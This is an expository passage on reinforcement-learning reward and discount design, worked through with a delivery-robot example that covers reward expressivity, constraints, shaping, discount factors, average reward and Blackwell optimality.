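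u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

So putting the same step in front of two futures shrinks the difference between their utilities by a factor that doesn't depend on the futures, and never reverses it. When B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A). If we call u(t) the reward for step t, this is the recursion that defines the return.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if some reward r(t) and discount γ(t) rank every lottery as the preference does. The reward is unique apart from its scale. The discount may vary from step to step, and a constant discount requires the stronger condition that the same factor holds at every step. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

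They also show how to find the numbers by asking the designer to compare one-step and two-step histories. If one delivery has a utility of 2 and two deliveries in a row have a utility of 3.8, then γ = 3.8/2 − 1 = 0.9.

### Acceptable policies that no reward can single out

A goal breaks the fifth axiom when the past changes which future is better. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found such goals in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In their set-up, the environment is fixed and the designer divides the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable. A reward expresses the goal if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal values from that state.

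Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two corridors, and in each one it can keep left or right. The people there don't care which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both. So left-left (LL) and right-right (RR) are acceptable, while LR and RL are not. The value of a policy is the discounted reward from corridor 1 plus the discounted reward from corridor 2, and each part depends only on the side that the robot uses there. Therefore

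V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

because both sides of the equation add up the same four numbers. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. So no reward works, whatever the discount factor.

Enlarging the state fixes this. If the state includes the side that the robot used last, a reward of 1 for staying on that side is enough.

Abel and colleagues also describe a less interesting failure, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. If a robot starts charged and always docks when charged, its battery never runs low, so no reward can rank its policy higher for delivering slowly when low. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case from the beginning because the two policies produce identical histories, which leaves no basis for preferring one.

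For a known environment, a computer can check whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is the sum of its occupancies times the rewards. Once the computer has worked out the occupancies, the requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues' algorithm compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. It then uses linear programming to look for rewards that make the acceptable policies beat the unacceptable ones by the largest possible margin. If no positive margin is possible, no suitable reward exists. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment, provided that the rewards can be any numbers and not just values from a short fixed list.

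For each experimental setting, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher when those policies didn't have to have equal value.

They also tried a designed reward on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, a standard learning method quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the same method learned slightly different behaviour. The comparison favours the designed reward because the acceptable policies were built into it.

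A designer can make any deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this makes finding a reward for a single desired policy trivial. They ask instead for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because a learner in a complicated environment will rarely find the best policy, and the designer needs it to prefer the better of two imperfect ones.

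A reward can also stop working in a new environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. In a building with a known map, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But the list depends on the building, so no single reward expresses the instruction everywhere.

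### Limits that call for a coin toss

People often state a goal as something to maximise and a limit to respect. A constrained MDP represents such a goal with a main reward to maximise and further rewards whose expected discounted totals must reach given thresholds.

Suppose that normal deliveries are noisy and a building rule limits the robot to 5 of them, counted with the usual discount and starting from a low battery. The robot's best policy without this rule exceeds the limit, with 6.21. Among policies with one fixed action per state, the best one within the limit is to deliver slowly forever, which is worth 10. The robot can earn 11.94 by randomising. When its battery is low, it docks 61% of the time and otherwise delivers slowly, which results in 5 noisy deliveries by the same discounted count.

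The Bellman optimality equation implies that, with an ordinary reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so randomizing is never necessary. If a reward made the 61% policy optimal, docking and slow delivery would have to have equal value when the battery is low. Always docking would then be optimal too, even though it breaks the limit.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, makes the same point with a two-state example and also shows that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. The delivery robot's best policy does. If the robot starts with a full battery under the same limit, it should dock only 39% of the time when the battery is low, so its behaviour on a low battery can't be explained from the current state alone. Szepesvári adds that randomisation is hard to defend to a customer who asks why what they saw was decided at random. However,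 if the policy must be deterministic, checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

The noise limit breaks Independence. The designer prefers never docking to always docking, because always docking makes too much noise. Independence then requires the designer to prefer never docking to an even mixture of the two, since never docking mixed with itself is still never docking. But the mixture makes only 3.1 noisy deliveries and is worth 11.21, so the designer prefers the mixture. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints can also break Continuity.

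Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think that animals' goals often have this form. Bodies have lethal limits, they say, so an animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk within a budget. They don't see having several needs as a problem in itself, since the state can record how hungry or cold the animal is and the reward can weigh its needs accordingly.

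*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies Independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising. The axioms therefore allow agents that receive a bonus for varying their actions, which many learning methods use. Such an agent may have good reason to randomise, but only because its objective adds this bonus to the expected sum of a reward on states and actions.

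The standard response to the constraint problem is to subtract a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, so that the robot's reward for a normal delivery becomes 2 − λ. If λ is below 0.389, the robot always docks on a low battery and makes 6.21 noisy deliveries. If λ is higher, it never docks and makes none. At exactly 0.389, both policies and every mixture of them have a value of 10 when the robot starts with a low battery. The right policy is among these optimal ones, but the reward doesn't distinguish it from the others.

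Szepesvári's way around this is to adjust the penalty weight during training, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it while the policy doesn't. In a one-state simulation, this worked when the weight adjusted faster than the policy. When the policy adjusted faster, as was usual in papers at the time, it kept swinging between the two deterministic extremes. Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the version that worked. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can avoid the problem by solving for the occupancies directly, since the limits are linear in them.

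Enlarging the state helps if the limit applies to every run rather than to the average. The state can then record how many noisy deliveries are left, and the robot can no longer make them when the count reaches zero. This is an ordinary MDP with a deterministic best policy. It helps to check which kind of limit is intended before using a multiplier, because "at most five on average" allows some very noisy days.

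### Weights, risk and strict priorities

Most designers with several objectives combine them by taking a weighted sum of their rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward ranks policies as the combined goal does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

Suppose the robot serves two floors, and the designer wants to maximise service to whichever floor gets less. With equal weights, a robot that sends everything to the first floor scores as well as one that divides its deliveries evenly, and with unequal weights it scores better by ignoring one floor. The theorem also rules out goals that count how many targets a policy meets. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a similar result for goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state, such as copying an expert's pattern of visits.

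Caution about risk causes the same kind of difficulty. Skalse and Abate's example is a choice between a sure return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer may still want the 5. Economists would apply a curve such as a logarithm to the total, so that each extra gain counts for less. Applying the curve to each reward separately doesn't work, because the curved rewards don't add up to the curved total. Skalse and Abate prove that no other reward works either. For γ of at least 0.5, any reward that ranks all possible trajectories in the same order as the original reward only rescales and shifts the original returns.

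The reason is that a cautious agent's best choice can depend on how much reward it has already received. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer scores each strategy by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. The agent can only follow this second strategy if its state includes the first reward.

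In general, if the state records the date and the return so far, the designer can reward each rise in the curved total. This turns the cautious goal into an ordinary reward, but the number of states grows quickly, as it does whenever states have to record past events.

Some designers don't want to trade off their objectives. For them, a robot that injures somebody has failed, however many parcels it delivered. This breaks the Continuity axiom, because no gain in deliveries can balance a chance of injury, however small. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 result by Melvin Hausner, who showed that without that axiom, utility becomes a list of numbers compared like words in a dictionary. A later number matters only if all the earlier ones tie.

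Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular disaster makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The agent then needs only two numbers to rank lotteries: the probability of avoiding the disaster and the expected utility if the agent avoids it.

If every objective in these lexicographic MDPs is discounted, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs don't guarantee this, because a limit on averages violates the Independence axiom, which lexicographic MDPs satisfy. The proof for lexicographic MDPs doesn't directly cover the undiscounted probability of staying safe.

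The drawback of strict priority is that even a tiny difference in risk overrides any benefit. Suppose every delivery carries a one-in-a-million risk of knocking someone over, and docking carries none. A robot that puts safety first will never deliver anything. An ordinary reward with a penalty of P for each accident produces the same behavior once P reaches about 2 million, since a normal delivery is worth 2. So in a known environment a large penalty can imitate strict priority, but how large it must be depends on the smallest risk the robot faces. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon. For most robots, I expect the designer to find some rate at which they would trade safety against other goals.

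### A docking bonus that backfires

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer can easily write a different one. Suppose the robot is slow to learn that it should recharge, so the designer adds a bonus of 2.5 every time it docks.

A robot that delivers when charged and docks when low now has V(low) = 2.5 + 0.9 V(charged), and therefore

V(charged) = 2 + 0.45 V(charged) + 0.45 (2.5 + 0.9 V(charged)) = 3.125 + 0.855 V(charged)

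which gives V(charged) = 3.125/0.145 = 21.55. But a charged robot can also stay at its dock and collect the bonus at every step, which is worth 2.5/0.1 = 25. So the best policy is to dock for ever. Under the original reward this policy is worth 0, and the designer has lost all 13.79.

The robot is planning correctly, and a longer horizon wouldn't help, because docking earns a long-run average of 2.5 per step, while delivering and recharging earns 2.17. Docking becomes the best policy once the bonus exceeds 2, the reward for a normal delivery. A designer who tried a bonus of 1.5 would see no problem and might conclude that docking bonuses are safe.

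The mistake is to reward a means as if it were an end. Docking is useful only because it makes deliveries possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies agents that confuse people's instrumental goals with their final goals.

Giving the bonus only when the battery is low fixes the problem here, but not in general. If the robot also had an action that drained its battery and earned no reward, a bonus above about 8.4, with these numbers, would make it alternate between draining and docking.

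### Potential-based shaping

Designers add such bonuses for a good reason, since an agent learns faster if it gets some credit along the way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found in 1999 how to give this credit without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state is, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. The agent gains when it reaches a promising state and pays when it leaves one.

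Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these extras is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Over T steps, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same weight, so it cancels. This leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The return from a given start therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the order of the policies stays the same.

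Suppose the designer sets Φ(charged) = 1 and Φ(low) = 0. A robot that docks with a low battery receives an extra reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, while one that docks with a charged battery receives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. A normal delivery leaves the battery charged half the time, so its average extra reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55. A slow delivery receives no extra reward.

| State | Action | Shaped reward | Q∗ before | Q∗ after |
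|---|---|---|---|---|
| charged | deliver | 1.45 | 13.79 | 12.79 |
| charged | dock | −0.1 | 12.41 | 11.41 |
| low | deliver slowly | 1 | 12.17 | 12.17 |
| low | dock | 0.9 | 12.41 | 12.41 |

The values of both actions on a full battery fall by exactly 1, and the values on a low battery don't change, so the robot should still deliver when charged and dock when low. Docking forever from a full battery is now worth −0.1/0.1 = −1, so the loophole is gone.

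The best potential is V∗. The shaped reward of each action is then Q∗ − V∗, which for the robot is 0 for the optimal action in each state, −1.38 for docking on a full battery and −0.24 for slow delivery, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would act optimally. A designer who knew V∗ would not need to train anything, but a rough guess at it can still help.

Leaving γ out of the formula, so that the added reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), can change the best policy. With Φ(charged) = 50, a normal delivery from a full battery then has an average reward of 2 − 25 = −23. The robot gets the 50 back for docking at least one step later, when it's worth at most 45, so a charged robot would do better to stay at the dock. With the correct formula, even a potential of 50 doesn't change the best policy. In tasks that really end, the potential of the final state must be zero, or the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T)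 will reward the agent for ending in one state over another.

Shaping changes the reward without contradicting the Markov Reward Theorem, which makes the reward unique apart from its scale. The theorem concerns preferences between all finite histories, including those with different beginnings and endings. Shaping preserves only the order of policies that begin in the same state and run indefinitely.

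In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a linguistic expression whose meaning is the preference it stands for. On this view, the original and the shaped reward are two ways of writing the same instruction to the robot. People may still misread the shaped values. If Φ(charged) were 3, a full battery would have a value of 10.79 and a low one 12.41, which would wrongly suggest that the robot is better off with a low battery. Shaping preserves comparisons between actions in the same state, but not between states.

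## Choosing the discount factor

The delivery robot has used γ = 0.9 so far, for no stated reason. It needs a reason, because γ can change what the robot does. On a low battery, delivering slowly for ever is worth 1/(1−γ). Docking whenever the battery is low, and making normal deliveries otherwise, is worth

V(low) = 4γ / ((1−γ)(2+γ))

which gives the earlier 12.41 at γ = 0.9. Docking is better if 4γ > 2 + γ, which means γ > 2/3. With γ = 0.6, a robot that plans perfectly will never dock again once its battery runs low.

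### Horizons and half-lives

Most people can't tell how patient an agent is from its discount factor γ. Converting γ into an effective horizon or a half-life helps. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights on all steps. The half-life, ln 2/(−ln γ), is the delay at which a reward keeps half its weight.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Steps until a reward has under 1% of its weight |
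|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

More than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so the horizon isn't a cutoff. Values also become very sensitive to γ near 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by over 10%.

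With a step of one day, γ = 0.99 gives a reward a year away 2.6% of the weight of an immediate one. This may surprise a designer who chose 0.99 because it looked close to 1.

### What γ can stand for

Designers discount for several unrelated reasons, and each reason calls for different evidence about the number.

One reason to discount is time preference, meaning that the people the agent works for would rather have things sooner. The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for this kind of discounting in 1960, for preferences between endless streams of consumption. The two most important are independence and stationarity. Independence requires that if two streams agree on some dates, what happens on those dates doesn't affect which stream is better. Stationarity requires that if two streams start with the same item, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier leaves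 their order unchanged. Independence makes the value of a stream a sum with one term per date. Stationarity then means that each step of delay multiplies an item's contribution to that sum by the same constant, γ.

The axioms determine the form of the weights but not the value of γ, so the designer has to ask someone how they compare rewards at different times. If a manager is indifferent between a reward of 9 now and 10 at the next step, then γ = 0.9. The designer can test stationarity by asking the same question about steps 20 and 21, because the answer should be the same if stationarity holds.

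Independence is doubtful when rewards at different dates interact, as when a second delivery of the same newspaper is worthless. Pitis also objects that most axioms of this type concern streams that are certain, while an agent in an MDP chooses between gambles. According to a 2002 review that Pitis quotes, the discounted model "has little empirical support" as a description of people, but a designer can still adopt it as a standard for a robot.

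γ can also be the chance that the process continues, as in Shapley's games, so that the discounted return is the robot's expected undiscounted total before it breaks down. Maintenance records can supply the number, since a robot that lasts 1,000 steps on average has γ = 0.999. The half-life is then roughly the median lifetime, so about half of these robots will have broken down after 693 steps. This works only if the risk is constant. If old robots break more often, the state must include the robot's age.

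In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) add a further source of discounting, a change in the standard that people use to measure the reward, such as inflation when the reward is money. If prices rise 3% a year and a step is one day, γ would be 0.99992. The discount rates, −ln γ, add across sources, so the factors multiply. For example, a preference factor of 0.99 and a survival factor of 0.999 give 0.989. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the discount rates measured in humans and animals are ten to a hundred times larger than the risk of death alone predicts.

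Often none of this applies, and designers discount only because the sum of rewards would otherwise be infinite. They then can't use a survey or maintenance record to choose γ. The most they can ask is that the policy not depend on γ, which leads to Blackwell optimality, discussed below.

### γ as a tuning knob

Engineers also lower γ to make a calculation work better. They then need two discount factors, an evaluation factor that is part of the goal and a planning factor that is part of the method.

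Jiang and colleagues studied the difference in 2015. They supposed that an agent knows the rewards but has estimated the transition probabilities from m samples of each state and action. It plans in this estimated model with some γ, and a judge scores the resulting policy in the real world with a larger γ_eval. The planning loss is how far the score falls short of the best possible. Their bound on the loss, which *POMRL* (2022) restates, has two parts. The first covers the rewards that a short horizon overlooks, and is at most

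R/(1−γ_eval) − R/(1−γ)

where R is the largest reward. It shrinks to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second part covers errors in the model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with m. At γ = 0 the planner looks only at immediate rewards, so wrong transition probabilities can't mislead it at all. With little data, the best planning factor is therefore somewhere in the middle, and it rises as the model improves.

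The second part of the bound also depends on how many policies could be optimal at a given γ for some set of transition probabilities. A planner with fewer candidate policies has fewer ways to fit the noise in its data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counted these policies in randomly generated MDPs and found that their number grows gradually with γ, so reducing γ slightly protects slightly against overfitting. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that can't see the full state.

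The learning algorithm can also limit how high γ can be set. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3, a standard method for continuous control, failed once γ exceeded 0.99, although the task was finite and the goal was to maximize the undiscounted total reward. The researchers kept γ at a level where TD3 worked and learned a substitute reward, so that planning over a short horizon would still produce a high undiscounted total. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400.

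Lowering γ can also make an agent perform worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm while it ran. Some runs were much longer than others, and conventional discount factors consistently hurt performance. Setting γ = 1 solved the problem for a method that learns action values, but a method that adjusts the policy directly became too noisy without discounting.

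The best discount factor also depends on the task. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) had an agent collect 40 rewards on a grid and measured its total undiscounted reward. A horizon of about 16 steps worked best when the rewards were close together, and about 32 when they were scattered. A task with a large, distant reward that disappeared after a while needed a horizon of 128 steps. Their method learns action values for several discount factors at once, and learns how much weight to give each one in each state. Over a sequence of three tasks, the agent kept earning 36 to 40 of the 40 possible points. In the last task, though, five of the runs put most weight on discount factors that did worse.

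None of these settings describes what anybody wants. If an engineer lowered γ to 0.95 because the model was poor, "the robot cares little about next week" correctly describes the calculation but is a bad explanation of the robot's purpose.

### A goal the agent never reaches

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that robotics should mostly do without discounting. Their example is a corridor with positions 0 to 5, where 5 is the goal. The robot can move one position left or right. Each step from position *n* costs *n* + 1, and the costs stop at the goal. At position 0 the robot can also push against the wall, which costs 1 and leaves it where it is.

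Walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at 0 costs 1 at every step for ever, so without discounting it is infinitely worse. With discounting, the robot stays if

1/(1−γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

which holds for every positive γ below about 0.916. At γ = 0.9, for example, staying costs 10 and walking costs 11.43. The robot pushes against the wall for ever, and its policy is optimal.

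At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at position 1 moves to 0 and stays there, while one that starts at position 2 goes to the goal. A tester who starts every trial at position 2 or higher would therefore see nothing wrong.

Georgiev and colleagues accept that discounting might be fine where the future is highly unpredictable, as in financial markets. But a robot's costs are physical quantities such as time and energy, and energy used tomorrow matters as much as energy used today. They would minimise the undiscounted total cost and keep it finite by giving the robot an action that ends the task at the goal.

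A high enough γ makes the robot walk. As γ approaches 1, the total penalty for staying grows without limit, while the penalty for walking never exceeds 15. Georgiev and colleagues concede that a careful choice of γ could avoid the danger, but they still regard discounting as a heuristic, and choosing a γ very close to 1 as hoping that it will be close enough. The designer can easily calculate the threshold for a known corridor but not for an unknown one, and the threshold can rise quickly with distance. Moving the goal to position 10 would double the distance, raise the threshold to about 0.979 and quadruple the horizon the robot needs, from 12 steps to 49.

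The seriousness of the objection depends on what γ represents. If the robot had a 10% chance of being switched off after every step, staying at 0 would have the lower expected cost, so by staying it would be doing what its designer asked. If γ is there only to make a sum finite, the robot is missing its goal for no good reason, because the sum is easy to fix in another way.

### Preferences that reverse

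If an agent discounts with powers of γ, its preference between two rewards at fixed dates doesn't change as those dates approach. Most other weights lack this property. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 10 at some date or 12 one step later. If the earlier date is d steps away, the two options are worth 10γᵈ and 12γᵈ⁺¹. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.2γ, whatever d is, so the agent always prefers to wait if γ = 0.9 and never does if γ = 0.8.

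Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe people and animals, gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). Take k = 0.5:

| Steps until the earlier reward | Value of 10 | Value of 12 one step later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.85 | wait |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | either |
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.00 | take 10 |

Ten steps before a reward of 10 is available, the agent plans to wait one step longer for a reward of 12. When the 10 becomes available, the agent takes it instead. Its preference reverses because an extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a third when it is the first step, but by only a thirteenth when it follows ten others. To rule out such reversals for every pair of rewards, the ratio between successive weights must be constant, which means the weights are exponential.

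The Bellman equation can multiply the value of the next state by γ only because the agent will weigh the future in the same way when it gets there. An agent that discounts hyperbolically and plans with today's weights may find a policy that it won't follow tomorrow.

Hyperbolic weights can still arise for a sensible reason. Suppose the robot works in a building that is equally likely to be safe, where the robot has a 0.99 chance of surviving each step, or dangerous, where it has a 0.5 chance. Its chance of surviving the first step is 0.745. But a robot that has survived ten steps is almost certainly in a safe building, so its chance of surviving the eleventh is 0.989. The average weight therefore falls at a faster rate at first than later, even though the risk in each building is constant.

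Tannira and Bettencourt give the general formula. If the risk of ending per unit of time is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution with mean λ and shape n, the average weight at delay t is

(1 + λt/n)⁻ⁿ

When n = 1, this formula is the hyperbola in the table with k = λ. As n grows, the uncertainty shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches an exponential.

An agent with this kind of uncertainty should nevertheless stick to its plan. With λ = 0.5 and n = 1, surviving ten steps is evidence of a lower risk, and by Bayes' rule the average risk falls from 0.5 to 1/12. A reward of 12 one step later is worth 12/(1 + 1/12) = 11.08, which is more than 10, so the agent waits as it had planned. It would reverse only if it went back to its original estimate at every step. Such a reversal is another case of a missing state variable, and the agent can plan consistently once the state includes its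 belief about the risk.

### Average reward

When a process goes on indefinitely and nobody has a reason to be impatient, the designer can drop γ and maximise the average reward per step:

g = lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}], as T → ∞

A robot that docks when its battery is low has a charged battery two thirds of the time and earns 2 at each of those steps, so its average reward per step is 4/3. A robot that always delivers slowly averages 1, so average reward favors docking without requiring a discount factor. As γ approaches 1, the discounted values favor docking too. Under the docking policy, the value of a low battery multiplied by 1 − γ is 1.24 at γ = 0.9 and 1.32 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 4/3.

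The average alone doesn't say what to do in each state. For this the agent needs relative values h, which satisfy

g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

Only the differences between relative values matter. For the robot, h(charged) − h(low) = 4/3, so a full battery is worth 4/3 more than a low one over the entire future. Docking gives up the reward of 1 for a slow delivery and gains 4/3. This is easier to explain than a comparison between 12.41 and 12.17.

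The main weakness of average reward is that nothing that happens in a finite stretch of time affects it. A robot that wastes its first million steps has the same average as one that starts work immediately.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) warns that a tiny change in a policy can also make its average cost jump. In Georgiev's corridor, a robot that stays at 0 for ever has an average cost of 1. If it has any chance of setting off at each step, even one in a billion, and then keeps going, it will eventually reach the goal and its average cost is 0. This score gives little guidance to a learning method that improves a policy by small adjustments.

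Many algorithms for average reward avoid such problems by assuming that every policy eventually settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. Checking this assumption can be NP-hard, and even the delivery robot example violates it. A robot whose policy is to dock when charged and deliver slowly when low earns 1 at every step if it starts low, but never earns anything if it starts charged.

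Averaging also does not guarantee that a robot reaches its goal. Georgiev and colleagues consider a version in which the robot returns to the start each time it arrives and repeats the task. In the corridor, if the return takes one step, a round trip costs 15 over six steps, or 2.5 per step, while pushing against the wall costs 1 per step. The trip is better than pushing against the wall only if the robot receives a bonus of more than 9 for each arrival. In other problems, too large a bonus makes the robot choose a short, higher-cost route over a longer, lower-cost one, because it then arrives more often.

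### Blackwell optimality

A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. It always has the highest average reward, but whether a policy is Blackwell optimal also depends on rewards that don't affect the average.

Grand-Clément and Petrik illustrate this with a choice between three actions, which can be called a, b and c. Action a pays 1 immediately. Action b pays 6 after one step and −8 after two. Action c pays 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. Nothing happens afterwards, so all three have an average reward of zero. Their discounted values are

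- a: 1
- b: 6γ − 8γ²
- c: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

As γ approaches 1, these values approach 1, −2 and 8/9, so a is Blackwell optimal. But b is best when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Outside that range, a is best, though c ties with it at γ = 3/4.

A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a Blackwell optimal policy. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, so each state's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is therefore either always zero or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, there is some γ below 1 beyond which no two of their values cross. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor between that point and 1 is optimal at all of them.

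The same argument shows that the range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also notes. But it doesn't show that there are only a few intervals, and Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate any number of times, at any chosen values of γ, if the problem has enough states. So a policy that is optimal at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 may not be optimal at γ = 0.95.

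The Blackwell discount factor is the lowest number above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In the example it is 3/4, even though a is optimal from 1/2 upwards, because a planner using exactly 3/4 might return c. For the delivery robot it is 2/3. A designer who knows this number can set γ anywhere above it and use ordinary methods for discounted problems, though computation takes longer as γ approaches 1.

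This threshold may be hard to find. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper bound on it that uses only the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators of the probabilities. For the robot, whose threshold is 2/3, the bound guarantees a Blackwell optimal policy only if γ is within about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ of 1.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a much tighter bound. It replaces γ with an interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ), and compares only policies that differ in a single state. The threshold value of ρ is then a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients of bounded size. For the robot's two states, the polynomial is linear, b₀ + b₁ρ, and the paper's formula gives |b₁| ≤ 8. Since b₀ is a nonzero integer, the threshold ρ is at least 1/8, so the Blackwell discount factor is at most 8/9. The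 robot's γ of 0.9 is above this bound, which certifies it without solving the problem.

Larger problems can require much longer horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples with n states in which the required horizon is on the order of 2^(n/3), so it doubles with every three states added. *On shallow planning under partial observability* points out that a handful of states can push the threshold very high, even if the choice of γ hardly matters in the rest of the problem.

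Blackwell optimality is most attractive when a designer wants success first and speed second. For example, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it in text generation to select the shortest policy among those with the highest chance of success.

### Discounts that vary

A single γ treats every step alike, but some steps take longer or carry more risk than others. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the discount depend on the transition, so that the return becomes

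Gₜ = rₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …

where γₜ₊₁ is the factor for the move from step t to step t+1. A transition with a factor of 0 ends the task, because nothing after it counts. Tasks that end and tasks that go on for ever then fit into the same equations.

Suppose charging takes three steps instead of one. The designer can keep the robot's two states and give docking on a low battery a discount factor of 0.9³ = 0.729, while every other action keeps 0.9. The value of a low battery under the docking policy falls from 12.41 to 6.57. Slow delivery is still worth 10, so the robot should no longer dock.

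Pitis asks whether rational preferences allow this, and argues that they do. The argument starts from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and adds three. An agent must be indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour. Its preferences between plans must be the same just before and just after it acts. And what it does in the very distant future must eventually stop mattering. It follows that the utility of taking a in s and then following a plan Π is

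U(s, aΠ) = r(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

where Γ is a positive discount that can differ for every state and action. Nothing in the axioms makes Γ constant. Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem generalises part of this result.

Pitis uses an example to show that a constant discount excludes some reasonable preferences. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down but never climb up. Pitis assigns utilities to seven routes. If γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit five of the routes put the other two in the wrong order, and no other fixed γ removes the conflict.

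Γ can even be greater than 1 for some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. For example, a loop with factors of 1.2 and 0.7 is acceptable because their product over each circuit is 0.84. Earlier theorists ruled this out by considering an agent that repeats the 1.2 step for ever. Pitis replies that an agent needn't evaluate sequences that can't happen, just as a chess player needn't evaluate a game in which White makes the same pawn move every turn.

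A designer who only needs the best policy can always go back to a constant γ. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, there is a reward function that gives the same optimal policy and values. The values of other policies can change, however. For the delivery robot, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 keeps the best policy's values at 13.79 and 12.41 if the rewards become 7.24 for a normal delivery, 5.97 for a slow one and 5.52 for docking. But the value of always delivering slowly rises from 10 to 11.93, so its shortfall from 12.41 shrinks from 2.41 to 0.48. The new γ and rewards can therefore be used to find the best policy but not to measure how much worse another policy is.

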